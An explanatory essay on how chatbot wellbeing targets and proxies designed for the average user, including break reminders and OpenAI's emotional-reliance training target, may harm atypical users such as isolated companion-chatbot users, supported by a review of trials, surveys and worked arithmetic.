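# How chatbot wellbeing targets set for the average user can harm atypical users

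## What a wellbeing proxy is and how an average can mislead

People use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT mostly to get things done, but some also use them for company. A chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship is a companion chatbot, whether or not its maker sold it for that. Makers and regulators want to keep such use from harming people, but nobody can directly observe how well a user's life is going. They therefore need a wellbeing proxy, a measurable stand-in such as minutes of use per day, hours spent with other people, or answers on a loneliness questionnaire.

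Researchers also depend on proxies. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of ChatGPT use that measured participants' loneliness, socializing with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. All four are sensible measures, but they can move in different directions. Someone who starts chatting every evening may become less lonely and more dependent in the same month, leaving it unclear whether their life has improved.

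### Where a proxy acts

A developer can use a wellbeing proxy as a reward when training a chatbot. The developer has the model write many answers, scores them automatically and adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. If the score includes a penalty for encouraging attachment, the model becomes more likely to give answers that avoid the penalty.

A wellbeing proxy can also serve as a test before release. The developer runs a finished model through a set of conversations and counts how often it shows the unwanted behavior. A high count may delay the release.

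It can also become a product feature or a legal rule, such as the break reminders in China's 2026 rules on companion chatbots. A break reminder doesn't change the model. It appears after a set time of use, regardless of who the user is.

The proxy is optimized hardest during training, where a small flaw in the score can grow over many rounds into a settled habit of the model. This is the usual setting for Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where optimizing the measure too hard does not help the real goal, from a strong form, where it damages the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are.

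A target set for the average user can hurt some people even without Goodhart's law. The measure can remain good for the population as a whole and still improve when those people's wellbeing gets worse.

### The arithmetic of an average target

Call the change in user i's daily chatbot use ΔU_i, in hours, and the change in wellbeing that results from it ΔW_i, in points on some scale. The simplest possible link between them is

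ΔW_i = b_i × ΔU_i

so b_i is the number of points user i gains (or loses, if b_i is negative) from one more hour a day. An average target sets one desired value or direction of a proxy for all users because it suits the typical user. In this notation it follows the mean of b_i. If the mean is negative, the target is less use, and anyone whose own b_i is positive loses by it. Such a person is an atypical user. The word describes a fit between a person and a target, and it implies no diagnosis.

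Here is an example with invented numbers. For 95% of users, an hour less per day adds 0.2 points of wellbeing (b_i = −0.2). For the other 5%, it costs 1.0 point (b_i = +1.0). The average gain from an hour less is

0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.14

A company that ran a flawless experiment would see average wellbeing rise by 0.14 and adopt the rule. Out of every thousand users, 950 would gain a little and 50 would each lose five times what each of the others gained. The average change would be negative only if atypical users made up more than one in six users.

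Break reminders complicate this because they reach only people who use the chatbot for a long time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the atypical users are among the heaviest tenth of all users. A quarter of that tenth is then atypical, and the average effect of an hour less on the tenth as a whole is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 1.0 = −0.10. The reminder now harms the average member of the only group it reaches, although the average across all users is still +0.14. The heaviest users might instead be the ones a chatbot hurts most, and then the reminder would reach the right people. The arithmetic doesn't show which is true, but it does suggest caution about applying an average from ordinary users to extreme ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this mistake extremal Goodhart, where a relationship between proxy and goal that holds in the usual range may behave very differently outside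 it.

The formula is also too simple in at least two ways. It counts the sixth hour of use in a day the same as the first, and it keeps b_i fixed for each person.

### Displacement and compensation

Why would b_i be positive for one person and negative for another? One plausible reason is that chatbot time always takes the place of something. An hour's effect can be written as a difference:

b_i = (value to user i of an hour with the chatbot) − (value of whatever else would have filled that hour)

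Displacement occurs when chatbot time replaces human contact the user would otherwise have had. If the user would have spent the hour with a friend, for example, the second term is large and b_i is probably negative. Compensation occurs when the user would otherwise have had little or no human contact during that hour. The second term is then small, and b_i may well be positive.

In experiments on loneliness, how much a companion chatbot appears to help depends on what it is compared with. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, report that companion apps relieve loneliness. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), that line of work found that a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human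 stranger. The review also describes an experiment in which people texted daily with either a companion chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer, and loneliness fell further among those texting a human. (The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.) Which comparison matters for a given user depends on what that user would have been doing without the chatbot.

Heavy use may still harm isolated people. The difference above covers one hour, and chatbot use this month may change how much human contact a person has next month. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that companions can help isolated users, but that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and deepen loneliness, particularly in people who already lack human support. Both could happen to the same person at different times. *Perceived support from AI chatbots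 and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave survey, found that feeling supported by a chatbot predicted lower loneliness later on, but also more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

### Opposite effects behind a true average

Suppose a study finds that people who use chatbots less tend to be less lonely. A target built on that finding could still be wrong for someone for three reasons, each with a different remedy. Using chatbots less may reduce loneliness on average but increase it for a minority. The correlation may exist because lonely people use chatbots more. Or the loneliness scale may mean different things to different people.

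Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found good evidence in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that giving up AI assistants helps on average. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days, with a browser extension blocking access. Loneliness fell about 0.10 of a standard deviation further in the fourteen-day group, which is a small effect. Because the assignment was random, differences between the people in the two groups are unlikely to explain the result.

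The researchers also asked the fourteen-day group how their social interactions had changed. People described an improvement in 41.5% of the answers, little or no change in 42.3%, and worse or mixed interactions in 8.8%. Some people's social lives get worse in any fortnight, and these answers have no comparison group, so the 8.8% does not measure the share of atypical users. But the trial probably included too few atypical users, because it enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who gets most of their company from a chatbot would presumably have refused.

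Even with perfect recruitment, a trial of this design can't measure b_i for any one person. Each participant stopped either for two weeks or for a day, so the trial gives only the difference between two group averages. With the invented shares above, about 31 of the 625 participants would be atypical, roughly 15 in each group, and their losses would appear only as a slightly smaller average gain.

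To learn about individuals, researchers have to measure the same person many times. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) borrows an example from typing. Faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they have more practice, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster. A manager who relied on the first correlation and ordered everyone to speed up would get more typos from every employee.

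Fisher and colleagues tested how often group and individual results differ. They used six existing datasets with repeated measurements of mood, symptoms or heart activity, and calculated nine correlations both across people at one moment and within each person over time. The averages from the two methods agreed in four cases and disagreed in five. For example, the average correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure was 0.75 across people but 0.47 within a person. The within-person correlations also varied widely, with standard deviations 2.09 to 4 times those of the group correlations.

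That last ratio is less dramatic than it sounds, because the group correlations come from repeated measurements of the same people, so one would expect them to be close together. But chance doesn't explain the spread between individuals. For depressed mood and loss of pleasure, the spread was 0.23, whereas chance alone would produce about 0.07 with about 130 independent reports per person. In a few cases, the sign also flipped. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports that, in the same data, the correlation between fear and avoidance was always positive across people but negative for a small portion of individuals, who apparently became more likely to approach things when afraid.

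The closest well-studied case to chatbot use is social media. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) followed 63 Dutch pupils aged 14 and 15 for a week. The pupils completed 2,155 phone surveys, sent six times a day, about how happy they felt at that moment and how long they had used social media in the past hour. On average, they felt no better or worse after passive use (reading and watching without posting or replying). Individually, 46% felt better, 44% felt about the same and 10% felt worse.

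This is an example of the b_i idea in real data, but ten percent of this sample is only about six teenagers. Only two of the six analyses that tested for differences between pupils found them, those of overall passive social media use and of time spent passively on Instagram. The study was also observational, so it can't show whether scrolling cheered a pupil up or the pupil scrolled when already cheerful.

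It is also unsettled how large the harmed group is and whether it is a minority at all. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (2026), which collected 44,211 daily diaries from 479 adolescents over 100 days, reports that social media had negative effects on wellbeing, self-esteem and friendship closeness for 60% of them. For another 13.6%, it helped with some of these and harmed others. The two studies used different time spans, outcomes and sets of platforms, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the harmed teenagers would be considered atypical based on the earlier study but typical based on the later one.

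b_i also seems to change over time. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, measured 297 adolescents in two three-week periods six months apart. The adolescents' general level of wellbeing was quite stable, but the effect of social media on each adolescent's wellbeing had a correlation of just 0.11 between the two periods. A COVID-19 lockdown fell in between, and noisy estimates would also lower the correlation, so 0.11 probably understates the true stability. Even so, a label such as "benefits from use" may need updating within months.

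For chatbots, comparable person-by-person estimates of effects on wellbeing don't seem to exist yet. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized language models, comes close. It found clear differences between people in how their feeling of closeness to the chatbot changed from session to session, but closeness is a poor stand-in for wellbeing because a person could grow closer to a chatbot while doing better or worse. *Beyond Her* (2026) collected roughly the kind of data needed. In its two-week study, 102 users of role-play companions used them daily for a week and reported their mood three times a day, but the analysis compares groups of users. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) argues for study designs that follow the same users across many interactions, partly because a chatbot and its user adapt to each other, so a result from new users may not hold after thousands of exchanges.

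### Lonely people may use chatbots more

Chatbot use and loneliness can be correlated even if the chatbot does no harm, because people may turn to chatbots when they are lonely. If so, a target of less use would remove the symptom without reducing the loneliness, or would worsen it if the chatbot had been compensating. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) calls this pattern causal Goodhart, in which a proxy and a goal move together without one causing the other, so changing the proxy may do nothing for the goal. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a link between very high ChatGPT use and self-reported dependence, which could also arise without harm from the chatbot.

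Some evidence suggests that loneliness drives chatbot use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for companionship. There were also signs of the reverse, as increased use predicted increased loneliness on one of the study's two measures. Dunn, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, calls the first direction intuitive and the second more surprising and important. Folk and Dunn's analysis was exploratory, and they urge caution about it. If both directions are real, lonely people are overrepresented among heavy users and some of them are also getting lonelier from the use, which complicates setting a target from survey data.

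Following people over time doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for conversations with invented personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who engaged more with chatbots tended to spend less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people tended to have lower wellbeing. As the researchers say, this is consistent with chatbot use displacing time with people. However, they asked about in-person time only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use, so the same pattern would appear if users had lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to Character.AI. The researchers also doubt that the process works the same way for everyone, and suggest that it may depend on loneliness and offline support, among other things.

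### One scale, different meanings

Two people can both rate the statement "I feel lonely" 4 out of 7, one because they miss a particular person and the other because they are bored on Sundays. If both scores later fall by the same amount, their lives may not have improved equally, and a developer who sees only the scores can't tell whether they have.

The choice of scale can also change the conclusion. In Folk and Dunn's data, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but no significant decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness but had no significant effect on emotional state or general psychological wellbeing. A company that used loneliness as its proxy would have counted the two weeks as a success, while one that used mood would have found no significant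 effect.

Some wellbeing scales partly measure human contact. The six items that Zhang and colleagues used cover life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging in a community, and having people who give support. The last two are directly about other people. Someone with hardly any living contacts will score low on them even in a good month, and someone who sees more people will tend to score higher partly because the scale includes these items. So part of the link between in-person time and wellbeing in that study may come from the choice of questions.

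Minutes of use, the proxy behind a break reminder, can mislead in the same way. In Zhao and colleagues' sample, 84.4% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so an hour of use was usually spent on work or practical questions. For a companion user, the same hour might be the only conversation of the day. Daily time spent with AI was not detectably related to how much participants' loneliness fell when they stopped using it, but loneliness fell more among those who had held an account longer. A reminder based on the day's minutes would therefore have been a poor guide to which participants would benefit from a break.

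## What the ChatGPT trial and the Character.AI survey found about heavy use

A limit on daily minutes is based on the assumption that heavy use does harm. The best-known evidence for that assumption comes from the ChatGPT trial mentioned earlier, which OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything they liked), which gave nine conditions of about 109 people each.

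The four outcomes came from questionnaires. The loneliness scale measures how often a person lacks company or feels left out, and the socializing scale measures how many relatives and friends they see, confide in and could call on for help. The other two scales measure emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning signs of something like addiction.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in the first version of their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though this advantage shrank at high levels of use. They also reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence. The abstract of the latest version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, omits these findings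 and reports no significant effects of the nine assigned conditions.

Whatever condition they were assigned to, participants who used the chatbot more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it, show more problematic use, and socialize less with other people. This is a correlation, and the random assignment doesn't help to explain it because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. For example, a participant whose partner moves out in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth week and may also spend more evenings talking to ChatGPT. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day wouldn't remove this problem. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang was wary of people concluding from the results that more use necessarily does harm.

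Heavy use was also quite modest in this trial. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. The heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day. Any rule for people who talk to a chatbot for three hours a day would have to be extrapolated from usage of less than half an hour, which is another example of the extremal version of Goodhart's law.

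### Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot

Every participant in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how anyone would have fared without one. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary of the research, notes that this makes it hard to separate ChatGPT's effects from influences such as seasonal changes in mood.

The missing comparison matters most for lonely participants. Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots, Research Finds* reports that people who were lonely before the study felt worse after it. Even if that is right, the chatbot may not be the cause, because people who start a month lonely usually end it lonely, and some get lonelier, with or without ChatGPT. The trial also recruited ordinary adults, with a mean age of 39.9, without selecting for isolation. Fang told AI Frontiers, in *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, that a follow-up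 study could screen for people who were already severely lonely.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a larger French experiment that did include people without a chatbot. Three researchers assigned half of 12,365 adults to hold personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days, while the other half went about their normal lives. The chatbot group enjoyed their conversations but became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives compared with the other group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

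This is much better evidence that chatbot use displaces time with other people than the MIT and OpenAI trial, because the researchers assigned the chatbot use and participants' time with others fell. But the result is an average over a general adult population. Most participants presumably had friends or family to see, and the researchers told them to start a kind of conversation that many might never have sought out.

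By contrast, a smaller experiment found that using a companion chatbot had no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to text with a companion chatbot or to play text-based word games for 10 minutes a day over 21 days. A study of this size could easily have missed a small effect, and the word games may have displaced human contact about as much as the chatbot did. People who wanted social connection more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. The average may therefore hide real differences between people, although these links are again correlations.

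### OpenAI's analysis of everyday use

OpenAI published a companion usage study by Phang and colleagues alongside the trial. According to Silicon Canals, the study centered on an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions. Gizmodo, which credits the work to MIT, reports that the study also followed about 6,000 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode over three months and surveyed 4,076 users.

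The study of everyday ChatGPT use had an advantage over the trial because people used ChatGPT for their own reasons and for as long as they liked. Emotional conversations were rare overall, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. An average across all users will therefore mostly reflect people who ask ChatGPT for things like recipes and code. The study also found a link between very high use and self-reported dependence. It is even harder to tell from this link than from the trial's correlation whether heavy use causes dependence, because the users chose everything about their use.

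### Intensity and companionship on Character.AI

The trial's participants were mostly not companion users. A survey of Character.AI users gets closer to the people in question. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the platform for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, with 464,687 messages in all. (*Living with AI Companions*, the year-long study discussed earlier, is a separate paper on the same platform.)

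*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), the journal version, used a seven-question scale to measure how intensely people used chatbots, and its supplement prints the scale in full. Only one question is about time. The average answer fell between "10 to 30 minutes" and "31 to 60 minutes" a day, so a typical respondent spent about as long with chatbots as the heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial. The other questions include whether chatbots are part of a person's daily routine, whether they are proud to use them, and whether they feel out of touch after a while without them. Someone with a high score is attached to chatbots and has made them part of the day, but does not necessarily spend many hours using them.

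People who used the chatbot more intensely reported higher wellbeing, by 0.27 for each standard deviation of intensity. That is probably about a quarter of a point on the original scale from 1 to 7. The paper calls its coefficients standardized, but the models' intercepts are around 4.5, which only makes sense if wellbeing was not standardized.

This result makes it hard to use attachment as a proxy for wellbeing. People who scored higher on the intensity scale also reported higher wellbeing, even though the scale includes feeling out of touch without a chatbot, which sounds like a warning sign. Some of the link could be an artifact, because people who tend to agree with any statement will score higher on most of the intensity questions and on four of the six wellbeing questions. The link also disappeared in the researchers' model of the chat histories. Still, the survey doesn't support a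 target of less intense use for everybody.

Companionship went the other way. The researchers measured it in three ways, and all three pointed to lower wellbeing at a given level of intensity:

| How the researchers identified companionship use | Difference in wellbeing |
|---|---|
| The user named it as their main purpose | −0.48 |
| The user described the chatbot in relational terms, such as "friend" or "partner" | −0.32 |
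| One standard deviation more companionship sessions in the chat history | −0.27 |

The first measure includes only 11.8% of respondents, or about 133 people, while the second includes 51.0%. The table compares people with the same intensity of use, but the first two gaps shrink to 0.22 and 0.14 in models that account for the size of a user's social network and leave out intensity.

### What intensity and self-disclosure add

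The paper reports that the gap between companionship users and others was wider among intense users. It would be easy to read this as meaning that companionship users did worse the more intensely they used chatbots, but the coefficients don't show that. Among people with another main purpose, one standard deviation more intensity went with 0.30 more wellbeing. The interaction term, which is the difference in that slope for companionship users, was −0.31. Adding the two gives their own slope:

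0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Companionship users' wellbeing was about the same at every level of intensity, and the gap widened because everyone else's wellbeing rose with intensity. With only about 133 companionship users, a modest rise or fall is still possible, but the estimate gives no reason to expect that cutting back would go with better wellbeing for them.

Self-disclosure looks more worrying. The researchers measured it by asking how comfortable people felt telling chatbots personal things. Among users whose main purpose was not companionship, one standard deviation more disclosure went with 0.08 more wellbeing. Among companionship users, it went with 0.30 less (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Confiding in a chatbot may lower wellbeing, or people may confide because they are already worse off. The second explanation is plausible because, in the donated chats, messages that disclosed a lot often concerned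 emotional distress (60.8%) or suicidal thoughts (18.0%).

Both interactions depend on the first measure of companionship. When the researchers instead measured companionship by people's descriptions of their chatbots, the intensity interaction was 0.01 and the disclosure interaction was −0.11, and neither was statistically significant.

### Small networks and the press account

The paper's most relevant results for isolated users concern how many relatives and friends a person can talk to about private matters. Having a network one standard deviation larger was associated with about half a point more wellbeing, a stronger link than any for chatbot use. The companionship gap should be smaller or reversed among people with few confidants if companionship chatbots compensate for a small network, and larger if they hurt isolated people most.

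Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of either. The interaction between companionship and network size was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.28). They also ran an equivalence test to check whether the effect was too small to matter, and concluded that it was, which seems a little strong. They set the threshold at 0.10 in either direction, but the interval in the results table extends beyond that range, so the test presumably used a different scale. On the wellbeing scale, the companionship gap for someone with a small network could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5 of a point, even ignoring the uncertainty in the average gap.

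The interaction between network size and *intensity* was clearer, at −0.11. The table below uses the paper's coefficients to estimate how many points each kind of user's wellbeing was from the average. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the mean.

| | Low intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| Large network | +0.37 | +0.65 |

Intense users were better off in both rows, and the difference was larger among people with small networks (0.72 points against 0.28). The researchers instead compare people with large and small networks. The advantage of a large network was smaller among intense users, which they interpret as a sign that heavy engagement with chatbots may weaken the benefits of human relationships. But the numbers are equally consistent with chatbots making up for part of what a small network lacks. Because an interaction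 term is symmetrical, further analysis of these coefficients could not favor either reading.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own account of the study, is hard to reconcile with this. It reports that intense use among people with smaller networks was associated with poor wellbeing, most strongly when companionship was their main purpose. The claim about intense use is true only in that these users' wellbeing was slightly below the overall average. It was well above that of people with equally small networks who used chatbots less intensely. The claim about companionship would need a model that combines companionship, intensity and network size, and the paper's tables contain no such model.

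The confusion may come from an earlier version of the paper's abstract, in which Zhang and colleagues listed a lack of strong human support among the factors that strengthened the link between companionship and low wellbeing. The newer abstract leaves this out. The press account also quotes Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, as saying that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. Some respondents did describe that, but the survey measured wellbeing only once, so its scores can't show whether anyone became lonelier.

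This discrepancy matters because the same press office account says the researchers hope to identify interventions such as usage limits. Someone who read only the account would probably expect a limit to help isolated heavy users, but the paper's coefficients, taken at face value, imply that it would hurt them.

### Replika users before and after

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did look at change over time, in users of Replika, an app that offers a virtual friend or partner. The researchers found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the largest Replika community on Reddit. They collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first Replika post. They did the same for three comparison groups: people who discussed general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who discussed voice assistants,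 and people who never posted about AI assistants.

The researchers then matched Replika users with similar people in the comparison groups and calculated a difference in differences, which is the change in the Replika users' language from one year to the next minus the change in the comparison group's language over the same time. If everyone on Reddit became gloomier in 2023, for instance, the subtraction removes that shift.

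Replika users' posts came to focus more on relationships and expressed more grief. They also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts. Interviews with 18 users of companion chatbots also had mixed results. Interviewees valued the emotional support and used chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations, but also showed signs of over-reliance and withdrawal from other people.

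The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and there is a specific reason to doubt that. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, interviewees often turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup. A chatbot can't cause a bereavement, though it may make someone readier to write about grief. If many of the Reddit users also turned to Replika at such times, their language would have become more negative after that date even if Replika had helped them.

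There is some evidence against this explanation. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that people in Folk and Dunn's year-long study did not use chatbots more for company after a major life event. But that sample consisted of ordinary adults, and people who post about "my Replika" are a much more committed group. The Reddit results may therefore not apply to companion users who never discuss their chatbot in public.

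Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, suggests that a companion's constant support makes human relationships seem more demanding, until people stop reaching out to others. This is plausible, but the Reddit data don't measure whether people reached out. The university also says the findings don't definitively show whether relying on AI for emotional support does good or harm.

### The objection that isolated users are harmed most

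These findings are a serious objection to treating isolated people as atypical users, because chatbots may harm isolated people most. If so, a target of less use would protect them, and exempting them from it would give companies an excuse to keep their loneliest customers talking to chatbots.

Character.AI users with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose and more willing to disclose personal things. The combination of the two was associated with the lowest wellbeing. Folk and Dunn found links in both directions, which suggests how this could become a loop. In the French experiment, people assigned to confide in chatbots spent less time with others, at least on average.

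An isolated person also has less social contact to begin with, so each loss matters more. If a chatbot leads someone with twenty friends to skip a phone call, the friendship will probably survive, and they still have nineteen others. For someone with two friends, the same skipped call puts half of their social life at risk, and fewer people are around to notice that they have withdrawn. So b_i could be positive for one evening even as the person's next month gets worse.

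In the survey's supplement, one respondent said they had stopped making friends because of chatbots and become very lonely. Another felt more introverted because chatbots met some of their need to communicate with real people. Loneliness motivates people to seek company, so a chatbot that relieves the feeling without providing company could remove that motivation. But the supplement also quotes someone who had lost a close friend and felt that a chatbot was like gaining a new one, and several people who practiced social skills with chatbots. The supplement gives selected examples and no counts, so it can't show which experience is more common among isolated users.

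A chatbot's limits may also matter more to people with nobody else. In the experiment with first-year students mentioned in the last section, the chatbot expressed more empathy than human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Someone with a family can do that at home, but someone whose only regular conversation is with a chatbot may have no one to care for.

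Some evidence points the other way. The UBC researchers stress that their study does not show that chatbots make people lonelier, and the chatbot seemed to ease students' negative mood. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a Chinese study in which severely lonely students became less lonely with Replika than with standard support. This result goes against the objection, and the study comes closer to testing it directly than anything in the Character.AI survey, although students surrounded by classmates differ from, say, a housebound 80-year-old.

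The objection combines two claims, that chatbots harm isolated users at all and that they harm them more than other people. A target of less use would suit isolated users as long as the first claim is true. An isolated person who loses 0.1 points of wellbeing per extra hour would still gain by cutting back, even if most users lose 0.2. The lack of an interaction between companionship and network size therefore doesn't support the idea that isolated people are atypical. Taken at face value, it suggests that companionship use goes with lower wellbeing for them much as it does for everyone else.

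The first claim matters more for inequality, the worry in the title of *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, an article that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in September 2026. Here the survey gives a rough sense of scale. A network one standard deviation smaller went with a three-percentage-point higher chance of naming companionship as the main purpose. Even if companionship use lowered wellbeing by the full 0.48 points, this route would account for

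0.03 × 0.48 ≈ 0.014 points

of the roughly half a point that separates people with smaller and larger networks. By this estimate, companion chatbots currently add almost nothing to the average gap between isolated and connected users of Character.AI. The cost to an individual companionship user could still be considerable, and the average gap would grow if many more isolated people took up companions.

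### What a one-time survey can settle

The calculation above assumed that the correlations were causal. A cross-sectional survey, which asks each person once, can't establish that, and comparing isolated users with others makes the problem worse. Let user i's wellbeing be

W_i = a_i + b × U_i

where U_i is daily use, b is the true effect of an hour, which is the same for everyone within one group, and a_i is how well the person would be doing without the chatbot. The slope that a survey finds in that group is

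slope = b + Cov(a, U) / Var(U)

The second term, selection, is negative if people who are doing badly anyway use chatbots more, and positive if people who are doing well use them more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra hour of chatbot use raises isolated users' wellbeing by 0.2 points, but the unhappiest of them use chatbots most. If this selection effect contributes −0.5 to the survey slope, the slope for isolated users will be −0.3. Suppose also that an extra hour lowers well-connected users' wellbeing by 0.1 points and there is no selection effect, so their slope is −0.1. A researcher would see that heavy use goes with lower wellbeing in both groups, more strongly among isolated users, and might recommend limits for isolated users even though they benefit from the extra time.

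A correlation can also make chatbots look helpful when they are harmful. On Character.AI, the link between intensity of use and wellbeing was more positive among people with small social networks. This could mean that chatbots compensate for a lack of social contact. It could also mean that isolated people who are severely depressed lack the energy to keep up with several characters, while those in better spirits enjoy them, in which case the chatbots might be harming both groups.

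Surveys of current users also miss everyone who has left, such as people who deleted Character.AI because it was ruining their sleep, or who made friends and no longer needed it. Half of the respondents had used the platform for more than a year. If people harmed by chatbots tend to quit early, a sample with this many long-term users will make intense use look safer than it is.

The survey is more reliable as a description of who uses chatbots for what. It shows that isolated users are somewhat more likely to use chatbots for companionship, and that people who do so are, on average, doing worse than other users. A company could reasonably use the second finding to decide whom to check on, but it would be a mistake to infer that these people would feel better if they used chatbots less.

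The French data may already allow a better test. If 5% of the 12,365 participants were isolated at the start, each half of the experiment would include about 300 of them, enough to detect a fairly large difference in how they responded. But this would only show the effect of introducing chatbot conversations to isolated people. A usage limit takes conversations away from people who have come to rely on them, and the effect of stopping may not be the reverse of the effect of starting.

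## OpenAI's training target for emotional reliance

OpenAI uses the term "emotional reliance" for attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT suggests a break to users in very long sessions, but OpenAI's main response to worries about emotional reliance was to change how the model answers people who seem too attached.

OpenAI was concerned about emotional reliance before it set this target. In an earlier post, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI's Joanne Jang promised more tests of model behavior that could affect people emotionally. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company wrote that it cared more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. It also reported that GPT-5, its new default model, was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance.

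### How the concern became a score

OpenAI updated the default model again on October 3, 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the five-step process behind the update. Staff first mapped the kinds of harm that could occur, then measured them using tests, real conversations and user research. Outside experts in mental health and safety reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then changed the product and the model. It changed the model through post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text and shapes how it answers people. Finally, OpenAI measured the results and made further changes where needed.

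OpenAI describes sensitive conversations, and good and bad answers to them, in detailed written guides it calls taxonomies. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the answers of different models. OpenAI uses the taxonomies to train the model and to track its performance. If a taxonomy is wrong about some kind of user, the model will learn the mistake in training and the tests will count it as correct.

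OpenAI's taxonomy for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning use, such as exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of the rest of a person's life. This is already much better than a time limit, which could flag a retired teacher who chats about novels for two hours a day but still goes to choir practice and is not emotionally reliant. A time limit could also miss someone who chats for twenty minutes a day and has stopped answering their sister's calls, which might be a sign of emotional reliance.

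The words "at the expense of" also bring the definition close to displacement. Someone who has no human contact can't lose it to a chatbot, so unless their wellbeing or duties suffer, they fall outside the definition even if they talk to ChatGPT every night. (They might still miss out on contact they would have gained later, which is harder to detect.) The definition therefore separates compensation from displacement fairly well, but the model has to apply it using only what a user has typed, and "you're the only one I talk to" could come from someone who has replaced human contact with ChatGPT or from someone who had none to replace.

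### What the figures measure

OpenAI published these results for emotional reliance:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Weekly users who show signs of heightened attachment | about 0.15% |
| Messages that show such signs | about 0.03% |
| Non-compliant responses in real use | about 80% fewer than with the August version of GPT-5 |
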